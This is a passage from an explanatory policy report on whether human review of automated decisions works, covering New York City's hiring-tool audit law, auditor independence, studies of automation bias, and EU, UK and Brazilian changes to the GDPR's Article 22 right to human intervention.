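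The law also does not require auditors to look at human reviewers. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the law that go beyond the minimum to cover governance and risk assessment, but an employer can buy a cheaper audit without them.

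Human involvement helps determine whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can say that its recruiters give more weight to interviews and conclude that it needs no audit. Nobody independent checks that claim, because the employer must hire an auditor only if the law covers the tool. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can avoid the safeguard by saying that a person makes the decision.

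*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents that 391 employers should have published if the law applied to them. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and contacted the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit report.

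The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs did not count. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The sample consisted largely of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about low-paid work.

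The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. *Auditing Work*, a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Some auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Withholding an audit would make financial sense, because an employer that commits one violation every day for a year faces a maximum penalty of $547,500, while a published audit showing a disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim. The study concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime".

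For a later study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports contained 116 audits by 11 auditors and covered only about 2% of America's 500 largest companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

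The data were also incomplete in 83% of the audits. The employers did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and auditors leave such applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 28 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 30%. The impact ratio is 28% divided by 30%, or 0.93, which is close to parity. But if another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black and the tool rejected all of them, the selection rate would be 28 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.62.

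Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation wherever audits disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants probably did not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a large share given that some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness.

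Dunham (2026) reported on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). In about one in six audit reports, the auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats real people. Audits may also pool data from several employers and many kinds of job, so a tool that favoured men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs could look balanced overall.

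The city did little to correct any of this. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then headed the department responsible for enforcing the law, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, suggested one reason in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by DCI Consulting Group, which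 sells these audits.

The Comptroller also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some concerning the auditors' independence. The department had found only one problem. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review missed employers that had published nothing. Those employers may have included the worst offenders.

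The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to look for such violations, while the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. The department's approach may be changing, as it has a new commissioner and more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement of the city's consumer and worker protection laws generally.

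Supporters of audits could reasonably blame the design of this law. It lets employers decide whether they need an audit, sets no standard to pass and creates no central register of results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such a register, along with standard formats and a ban on overwriting old reports. But employers lobbied over the law's definitions, and companies elsewhere would have the same reasons to seek weak rules.

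### Keeping auditors independent of their clients

Even a well-designed audit is of little use if the auditor is afraid to lose the client. Raji and colleagues collected evidence on this from other industries. When car owners can choose who inspects their vehicles, they favour lenient inspectors. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Audit firms that hope to sell a client other services also tend to produce more favourable audits, as Arthur Andersen did for the energy company Enron.

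Having a regulator assign auditors is probably the best way to stop them depending on the companies they audit. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited company did. A regulator could do the same for banks' AI systems by charging every bank a fee and choosing who audits each one. The main difficulty may be finding enough auditors, especially if consultancies that already advise banks are excluded. Making companies change auditors regularly is a weaker remedy, because a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works.

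Accreditation means a recognised body confirms that an auditor is competent and can later withdraw its approval. In the schemes Raji and colleagues surveyed, accreditation was standard wherever companies chose and paid their own third-party auditors. Training and common standards also seem to matter. In one study, food safety inspectors assessing the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent. Auditors judging whether a credit officer's review is meaningful would be applying a vaguer standard, so they might disagree even more.

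Someone also has to check the auditors. After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, and there is evidence that auditors subject to its inspections do better work. Financial auditors who break independence rules can be fined or banned from the industry. AI auditors could face similar penalties if they approved a review process without examining it. But the rules would need to protect auditors who report problems, since companies have threatened outside researchers with legal action for studying their systems.

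Liability can also discourage companies from publishing results, as it seems to have done in New York. One compromise is to follow the same American accounting board, which keeps some of the faults it finds in an audit firm confidential if the firm corrects them within 12 months. An employer could have a similar period to fix a biased tool or an overloaded review team before the public learned of the problem. But applicants the employer had already rejected would not learn of it in time, and perhaps not at all.

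Auditors also need a right of access, and Raji and colleagues consider the lack of one the most serious gap in AI auditing. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data among the common obstacles for auditors. Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse access. NIST has companies run their facial recognition models through a controlled connection, so it can test them without seeing how the software works. Caputo would let courts examine confidential material under an order that keeps it from the public, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions about people's rights.

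To audit human review, an auditor would need access to the software and also to staffing records, performance targets and the times at which reviewers opened and closed files, preferably for the whole year. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them as cleaner during inspection periods. Credit officers who know an auditor is coming could likewise read every file carefully for a week, then go back to spending 84 seconds on each.

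## The case that human review cannot deliver what the right promises

If an auditor found that the bank's credit officer had 84 seconds for each file, the bank could give the officer more time, but sceptics of human oversight doubt that this would help much. They argue that even a conscientious reviewer misses many of a machine's mistakes and sometimes replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. If they are right, courts, regulators and auditors could fully enforce the duty and still leave applicants little better protected.

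### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made what is probably the most influential version of this argument. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used in government decisions. Some forbid decisions made without any human, some stress that officials remain free to overrule the software, and some ask for meaningful human involvement. All of them assume that people are able to do the job. The argument against them has this structure:

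1. Governments rely on human oversight to make it acceptable to use algorithms in decisions about people.
2. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that the policies assign to them.
3. A safeguard that looks sound but does not work helps flawed algorithms into use, and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.
4. Human oversight policies therefore give a false sense of security, and governments need a different main safeguard.

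Anyone can check the first premise by reading the policies. Experiments can test the second, and most of the argument depends on it, because oversight that caught most errors would not be a false safeguard. The third is also a factual claim, but it is about how institutions behave, which is hard to test in a laboratory.

A dispute over blame illustrates the third premise. Suppose the Dublin bank's software wrongly marks down people who have recently moved to Ireland, and the officer confirms 40 of the resulting refusals. The bank can say that a trained employee with the power to change the result approved each one. It might then discipline the officer and keep the software. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this scapegoating and argues that human review arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control.

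The law can also reward a company for adding a nominal reviewer. A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, which the Commission withdrew in February 2025, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gave companies a reason to say that a person was involved without explaining what the person did. It compares the practice to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is.

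Wilson and colleagues object mainly to the phrase "human in the loop". Early work on robotics involved an actual loop, in which sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the machine, and a person could step in and change those instructions. A credit decision has no such loop, because information about the applicant arrives from several places and the result goes out in an email. In ordinary speech, a colleague who is "in the loop" is merely informed and probably won't need to do anything. The phrase can therefore suggest control where a person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether any evidence supports the claim. This is good advice, but a misleading label does not itself show that the human reviewers are failing.

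Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often make a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A lawmaker worries that software lacks judgement and adds a person to supply it. But the combination has problems of its own, such as a person who stops paying attention because the software is usually right. Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and the software as one system, citing examples from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no side on whether people or machines should decide, and say they disagree with one another about it.

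### Whether reviewers catch machine errors

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overruling a right one. Research on automation bias mostly concerns accepting wrong outputs. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A credit officer makes the first kind of error by confirming a wrong refusal because the software recommended it, and the second by missing a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm.

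In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to diagnose ruptured knee ligaments from MRI scans. The clinicians assessed 200 ligaments both with and without AI assistance, in a randomised crossover design. The AI improved their performance overall, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with its help, and it affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

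Sceptics should use that figure carefully, because it is a share of the clinicians' mistakes, not of the AI's. Suppose the AI gave 100 wrong answers, and the clinicians corrected 90 of them but made 12 mistakes of their own. The ten they failed to correct would be about 45% of their 22 mistakes, even though they had been excellent overseers. The experiment shows that experts sometimes accept an AI's wrong answers, but not that they are unable to oversee it.

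A larger American study is stronger evidence for Green, because it included AI models with a systematic bias. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and co-authors showed 572 clinicians in 13 states nine written cases of hospital patients with breathing problems, between April 2022 and January 2023. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that more than 450 supplied data, perhaps because some did not finish. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard AI models made the clinicians more accurate, but biased models, whose errors they were supposed to catch, made them less accurate than they were without AI.

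The researchers also tested a popular remedy by showing some clinicians image-based explanations of the model's output, which regulatory guidance had suggested might reduce such errors. The explanations did not undo the harm. This poses a difficulty for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers to interpret a system's output correctly but cannot guarantee that an explanation will help them do it.

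Evidence on hiring is closer to the decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. *Check the box!* examined people using AI to screen job candidates, and found that how thoroughly they checked its output affected the quality of their decisions. Sceptics can cite this as automation bias in another field. But it also suggests that reviewers who check more carefully decide better, which would be hard to explain if review were useless.

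Studies of courts and probation services find more of the opposite failure, in which officials overrule a useful risk score. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In one field study that Green reviews, Kentucky judges making bail decisions were more likely to override a recommendation of release for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white defendants with the same rating. The judges were free to disagree with the software, as oversight policies require.

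Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites two studies in which probation officers made risk ratings less accurate by changing them. He also notes that differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court made the US federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm, advisory in 2005. The probation studies are better evidence because researchers can check who reoffended, but they have no comparable record of what the right sentence was. Some judges may have had good reasons to depart from the guidelines, though Huq doubts it.

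A broader review gives the sceptics qualified support. Wilson and colleagues report that Vaccaro and co-authors examined more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones. It also tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the person, and to improve it where the AI was not.

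The review compares the human and software together with "the better of the two" alone. Suppose a loan officer is right 80% of the time, the software 90%, and the two together 86%. By that measure, this is a loss, because the software alone would have done better. The applicant still has a better chance of a correct decision than with the officer alone. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this does not quite follow. If the software improved to 95% and the pair to 89%, the loss against the software would grow while more applicants got the right answer. The figures still count against a right to human review, because adding the officer would make decisions worse in both cases.

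### How far the findings apply to current AI

Almost all of these results predate the AI systems of late 2026. The knee-scan and hospital experiments used narrow models from 2023 or earlier, and most of the court evidence concerns simple scoring systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. Four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw its grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer.

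Many participants in the study by Faas and colleagues tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI seemed likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The study covered how people experienced the work and what they wanted from an interface, so its findings cannot show how many errors such overseers catch.

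Better models could make human review harder. Bauer argues that people lose the ability to oversee a system precisely when the system is good. If one in 500 refusals by the Dublin bank's software were wrong, an officer checking 300 refusals a day would see a mistake about every other day, and might stop looking for them. Newer AI could also help the officer, for instance by finding a payslip that contradicts a score. The older experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

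### Huq's case for a better machine

Even if reviewers could be trained to catch more errors, Huq doubts that people should have a right to a human decision. He examined state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, and asked what such a right could be for. Because people already choose an algorithm's purpose and data, Huq takes the right to mean human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person.

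If the aim is accuracy, he thinks the evidence often favours machines. In one study of domestic violence cases, using machine forecasts to decide whom to release could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. A human check might add errors to such a system, especially if it applies only to unfavourable decisions.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer corrects 60 of those 100, but also approves 90 of the 900 people who cannot repay. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 130. Huq's term for process that does more harm than good is "undue process". But whether the review was worthwhile depends on how the harm of a wrong refusal compares with that of a wrong approval, which is easy to miss in his argument. If the decision concerned emergency housing, many people would accept giving places to 90 families who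 did not qualify in order to keep 60 others from homelessness.

Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a shorter statement of Huq's position, adds that appeals may favour the wrong people. When schools and exam boards replaced cancelled exams with predicted grades in 2020, better-off families were better placed to appeal. Some might have persuaded a sympathetic reviewer to raise a correct grade, while pupils with stronger cases never appealed.

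The same article cites Michigan's MiDAS system, which flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. About 85% of those findings were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false, which the article calls not much better than flipping a coin. That comparison seems unfair to the reviewers. If 85% of flagged claimants are innocent, picking half of them by coin toss produces a group that is still about 85% innocent. Unless the reviewers had a much easier set of claims, they removed many false accusations. MiDAS is therefore evidence that review can help when a system is very inaccurate, but also that it still leaves many people falsely accused.

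Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's common performance standards. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality for later work. He would not let machines decide questions of ethics or cause and effect, or make predictions for which the state lacks good data. These limits would exclude much of what courts do, but not most credit or benefit decisions.

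This right would be easier to test in some ways, because an examiner can measure a system's error rate without asking what an officer was thinking. Huq's original article describes it as something courts could enforce, whereas the Psyche article recommends a compulsory audit or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits. Either route would need an agreed standard, and New York's experience with hiring audits suggests companies would lobby for a low one. Like an audit, Huq's right would give the Dublin applicant no grounds for complaint if a bank met the standard but wrongly refused her.

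### Whether better conditions would make oversight work

Defenders of oversight reply that most experiments test people in badly designed jobs. Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and co-authors in which effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. An exhausted officer lacks that control, and an officer whose manager rewards speed may lack the motivation.

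Green's own examples give this reply some force. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule", which an employer can change, and have many cases to review. To the extent that poor conditions explain the failures, Green's second premise should be narrowed to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms under their usual working conditions.

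There is less evidence for the remedies than for the problem. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that were especially likely to mislead clinicians, and proposed withholding the AI's opinion in that range, which they estimated would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested a similar idea in a simulation. Withholding doubtful predictions helped more when the human was better than the AI, but showing every prediction worked best when the AI was better. An employer would therefore need to know whether the human or the AI was better before deciding whether to withhold predictions, and an update to the AI could change that.

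*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews of the field mostly recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether they work. Individual experiments have tested remedies, including one on interfaces that make people think before accepting the AI's advice. But a regulator that ordered a bank to retrain its officers could not yet be confident that they would catch more wrong refusals. Human reviewers probably need more time and authority for real oversight, but nobody has established how much is enough.

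### Reasons for review besides accuracy

People may also want a human decision for reasons that error rates do not capture. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that automation changes a decision by favouring whatever can be expressed in numbers. They accept that people often review algorithms badly, so their argument does not depend on reviewers being good at catching errors.

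Huq is unconvinced by appeals to dignity. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a stranger judge her life in a few minutes, and may prefer an impersonal program. Some people surely feel this way, but that is a better argument for giving them a choice than for removing human review for everyone, and Article 22 already lets a person decide whether to ask for human intervention.

Accountability is harder to dismiss, since an official who signs a decision can be questioned about it. But Green's warning about scapegoats applies if the official had no real influence. Crootof and colleagues list many roles a human might play in an automated process, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, protecting dignity, taking responsibility, slowing the process down or merely preserving a job. They want lawmakers to say which role they intend. An officer who listens kindly to the Dublin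 applicant might protect her dignity and still fail to notice that her income is recorded wrongly. If the law does not specify the officer's role, a court has no clear way to decide whether the officer fulfilled it.

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that review can bring in new evidence. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose case Huq discusses, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee looked into the result and found the mistake. An applicant who asks for review can bring a payslip or explain an old debt, whereas no patient in the medical experiments could point out that a record belonged to someone else. A reviewer can see that the software used the wrong facts without being better than it at prediction.

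Huq accepts that this kind of review can remove some errors, and objects that it may add others across the whole system. But his evidence mostly concerns officials who disagreed with a score, which is different from correcting a false record. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against routine sign-off, where one person checks hundreds of outputs, than against a review that the affected person requests and takes part in. Article 22 provides for this second kind of review by giving people a chance to express their point of view, though that helps only if the reviewer considers what they say.

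### Green's alternative: prove that oversight works first

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public must then be able to examine the justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

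Suppose a welfare office wants software to recommend which claims to refuse. Promising that a caseworker would check each recommendation would not be enough. The office might have to run a trial in which caseworkers reviewed realistic claims, some with known errors, and publish how many errors they caught. If they caught one in ten, the office would have to find a different arrangement or do without the software. The office would have to show that the review worked before launch. If it had not run a trial, a claimant could point to that, and public bodies have lost cases before over similar gaps in their documentation.

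Caputo, who proposes an audit plan, also prefers testing, but Green would require public approval before the system affects anyone. That requirement could have mattered in Robodebt, where government lawyers had warned about income averaging before the scheme began. An agency that had to publish its reasons would have found such a warning harder to ignore.

But democratic approval is a weaker check than it sounds. SyRI had a basis in Dutch legislation, and a court still had to stop it. Reviewers may also perform better in trials than in their ordinary work, as they can when an audit is announced. The plan covers only government algorithms. Before it could help the Dublin applicant, legislators would have to extend it and decide who could give democratic approval to a private bank's software.

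Green's proposal also leaves open what reviewers should be compared with. An agency could show that caseworkers using the software make better decisions than the software alone, or better decisions than caseworkers without it. A system might pass one test and fail the other. If it failed and the agency abandoned it, officials would go back to deciding claims without it, with error rates that nobody had been required to measure.

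## The case for allowing automated decisions and correcting them afterwards

A bank or welfare office whose reviewers catch few errors could instead let the software decide alone, tell people that it does, and have an employee re-examine only the decisions that people dispute. The European Commission has proposed changes that would make this easier for companies. Business groups have campaigned for simpler data rules, and the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, wants lawmakers to restore parts of the proposal that EU governments have removed.

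Research on oversight gives this approach some support, because the evidence against routine sign-off is stronger than the evidence against reviews that people request. If an organisation can afford only a few good reviewers, it makes sense to assign them to disputed cases.

### What review on request saves

Suppose a lender makes a million decisions a year, of which 200,000 are refusals, and a proper review takes ten minutes. If a full-time reviewer works about 1,650 hours a year, the lender's choices look like this:

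| What the lender reviews | Files | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,000,000 | 167,000 | About 100 |
| Every refusal | 200,000 | 33,000 | About 20 |
| Contested decisions only, at 3% of the total | 30,000 | 5,000 | About 3 |

At €40 an hour, reviewing every decision would cost about €6.7 million, while reviewing only the contested ones would cost €200,000. Reviewing every decision would cost €6.67 per file, which hardly matters for a mortgage. But it would use up most of the first month's payment on a €10-a-month phone contract like CK's, and the operator might stop offering instant contracts.

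The saving is smaller than it first looks, because few people want a review of a loan they received. A fairer comparison is between three reviewers for contested cases and 20 for all refusals. Contested cases also probably take longer, because the reviewer has to read new evidence and answer the applicant. At 40 minutes each, these cases would need about 12 reviewers.

The Commission has not shown with figures how much human review costs. It presented its wider package as saving €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), but that total also covers changes to rules on cookies and other subjects.

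The arithmetic also leaves out people who are wrongly refused and do not ask for a review. Suppose 10,000 of the lender's 200,000 refusals are mistakes. About 15% of all refused applicants ask for a review, but people with good cases are more likely to, so suppose 30% of those wrongly refused do, or 3,000 people. Even if the reviewers correct all of those mistakes, 7,000 people remain wrongly refused.

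Far fewer people may complain in practice. According to the complaint in the *Lokken* case, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, the lender would receive 400 requests a year, and one person could review them all in under two weeks. Review on request therefore takes the least staff time when almost nobody uses it, but a regulator could not tell from the low number alone whether the software was accurate or applicants did not know they could object.

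Sampling would reduce this problem with little extra work. If the lender also reviewed a random 1% of the 170,000 uncontested refusals, it would spend another 283 hours and find about 70 mistakes. It could then estimate that about 7,000 people had been wrongly refused without complaining, look for what the mistaken refusals had in common, and reopen them. Neither the Commission's proposal for Article 22 nor the UK's new law expressly requires this.

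### The Commission's rewrite of Article 22

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The data protection part is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already postponed the AI Act's duties. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

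The Commission kept the three grounds on which Article 22 lets software decide alone (contract, law and explicit consent), along with the right to human review. It mainly wanted to change when a decision counts as "necessary" for a contract.

At present, the Dublin applicant can argue that an employee could have assessed her application, so the bank did not need to leave the refusal to software. The Commission's wording would defeat that argument, because the contract ground would apply even if a person could have made the decision. The bank would need to show only that it had to decide whether to lend to her, as it does for every loan application. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, reproduces the Commission's wording along with the changes that governments wanted.

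An employer could make much the same argument. The retailer whose software rejects 5,000 applicants cannot sign employment contracts without choosing whom to hire. Public bodies would gain less from this argument, because decisions about benefits do not usually depend on a contract.

Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The Commission also proposed rephrasing this right as a rule that an organisation may make such a decision "only where" one of the three grounds applies. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, called the present rule a general ban and objected that the proposal would make automated decisions easier.

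Changing the rule from a right with exceptions to a permission with conditions makes no logical difference, because a rule that allows something only on three grounds also forbids it on any other. The new form might have helped enforcers, since a company could no longer argue that someone has to object before there is a breach. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might have read conditions on a permission more generously.

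EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention a formality. The warning about automated decisions becoming the default seems right for private companies, because the contract ground would cover most of what lenders and employers decide. Whether human intervention became a formality would depend more on enforcement. The proposal would also have allowed companies to refuse more requests for personal data, which could make enforcement harder.

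The data protection authorities objected to the Article 22 changes less strongly than one might expect. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the package. They strongly urged lawmakers to reject a new definition of personal data, but EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), their summary of the opinion, lists Article 22 among the changes that "need fine-tuning". They asked for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound" and did not ask the Commission to withdraw them.

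### What EU governments did with the proposal

The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. The governments removed part of the rewrite early on. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text from February that seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure.

Later drafts were more of a compromise. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) sets out ICLE's view of the May draft. In that draft, the Council kept a reorganised Article 22 but restored the right "not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, and with it the prohibition that the Court of Justice had confirmed in *SCHUFA*. It moved the Commission's point about contracts from the article to recital 38. The June draft seems to have kept this arrangement.

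Barczentewicz considers the point about contracts the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22 and regrets its move to the non-binding preamble. The move may matter less than his regret suggests, because courts turn to recitals when an article is ambiguous, and "necessary" is ambiguous. If recital 38 is adopted, the Dublin bank will certainly quote it. The bank would then face a weaker constraint from the same recital, which is that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

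ICLE's other complaint is that the Council's draft would give the EDPB a larger role by requiring it to issue guidelines on the criteria for decisions based on profiling. This is less of a change than Barczentewicz implies, because the GDPR already gives the Board that task and the draft mostly updates a cross-reference to match the new numbering of Article 22. ICLE's point about accountability is stronger, since courts generally will not hear a direct challenge to the Board's guidelines, even though companies may feel they have to follow them.

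Ambassadors were due to approve the June draft, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Czech technology association AAVIT welcomed the delay in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), as did the industry group DIGITALEUROPE. More than 30 business associations had signed a joint appeal about the package. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in the wrong direction. These campaigns concerned data rules in general, so they are weak evidence that companies find Article 22 itself a heavy burden.

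The ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier compromise. Article 22 has received little attention since. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and cybersecurity reports but not automated decisions. This may mean governments had stopped arguing about Article 22 by then.

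It is still unsafe to assume that the June wording survived unchanged. Barczentewicz reported that the May draft deleted a separate article allowing companies to use personal data for AI. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the October mandate contains such an article again. A lawyer advising the Dublin bank would need to compare Article 22 in the two documents before relying on the compromise.

Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and talks with the Council cannot start until it does. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a position in February 2027.

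Parliament may be more protective than the Commission. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. The report largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the full Parliament has not yet voted, and the final text will depend on what it agrees with the Council. Until then, the current Article 22 applies.

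### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles on 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Other decisions no longer have to fit one of three exceptions.

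The four articles divide the subject as follows:

- **Article 22A** defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- **Article 22B** restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. The organisation needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal basis for the decision.
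- **Article 22C** lists the safeguards. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.
- **Article 22D** lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and on the safeguards.

Suppose the applicant had gone to a bank in Belfast instead of Dublin, and the bank had considered only her income and debts. The bank could lawfully let software refuse her without showing that automation was necessary or asking for her consent. It would have to tell her about the decision and, if she objected, let her put her case and provide a person to intervene.

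The British law is clearer than the GDPR in one respect, because its text includes the word "meaningful". A bank therefore cannot argue, as a bank in Dublin might under the GDPR, that any human involvement is enough. The regulations could make the test clearer still, for instance by stating that an employee who cannot change the result is not meaningfully involved. But a government that wanted to help business could also use them to count a fairly brief check as meaningful involvement.

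Enforcement may also depend on the priorities of the UK's data protection regulator. Barczentewicz notes that it now has a statutory duty to weigh privacy against innovation, competition and the prevention of crime. It might therefore accept a cheaper review process than a regulator concerned only with privacy would.

### Brazil's review without a person

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally let people ask for a "natural person" to review a solely automated decision that affected their interests. A 2019 amendment kept the right to a review but removed the requirement that a person conduct it. Congress had tried to restore human review in some form, but the president vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of consumer credit.

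Under the 2019 wording, a bank could answer a complaint by running the application through a second program. A program that checked the original data against new documents might detect a forged or missing payslip more reliably than a tired employee. But if the second program used the same false record as the first, it would probably refuse the applicant again, and she could not insist that a person look into it.

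If a company withholds an explanation on the grounds of trade secrecy, the law allows the regulator to audit the automated processing for discrimination. An audit could benefit many people at once, but it does not give any individual applicant a human reviewer.

### What each version gives an enforcer

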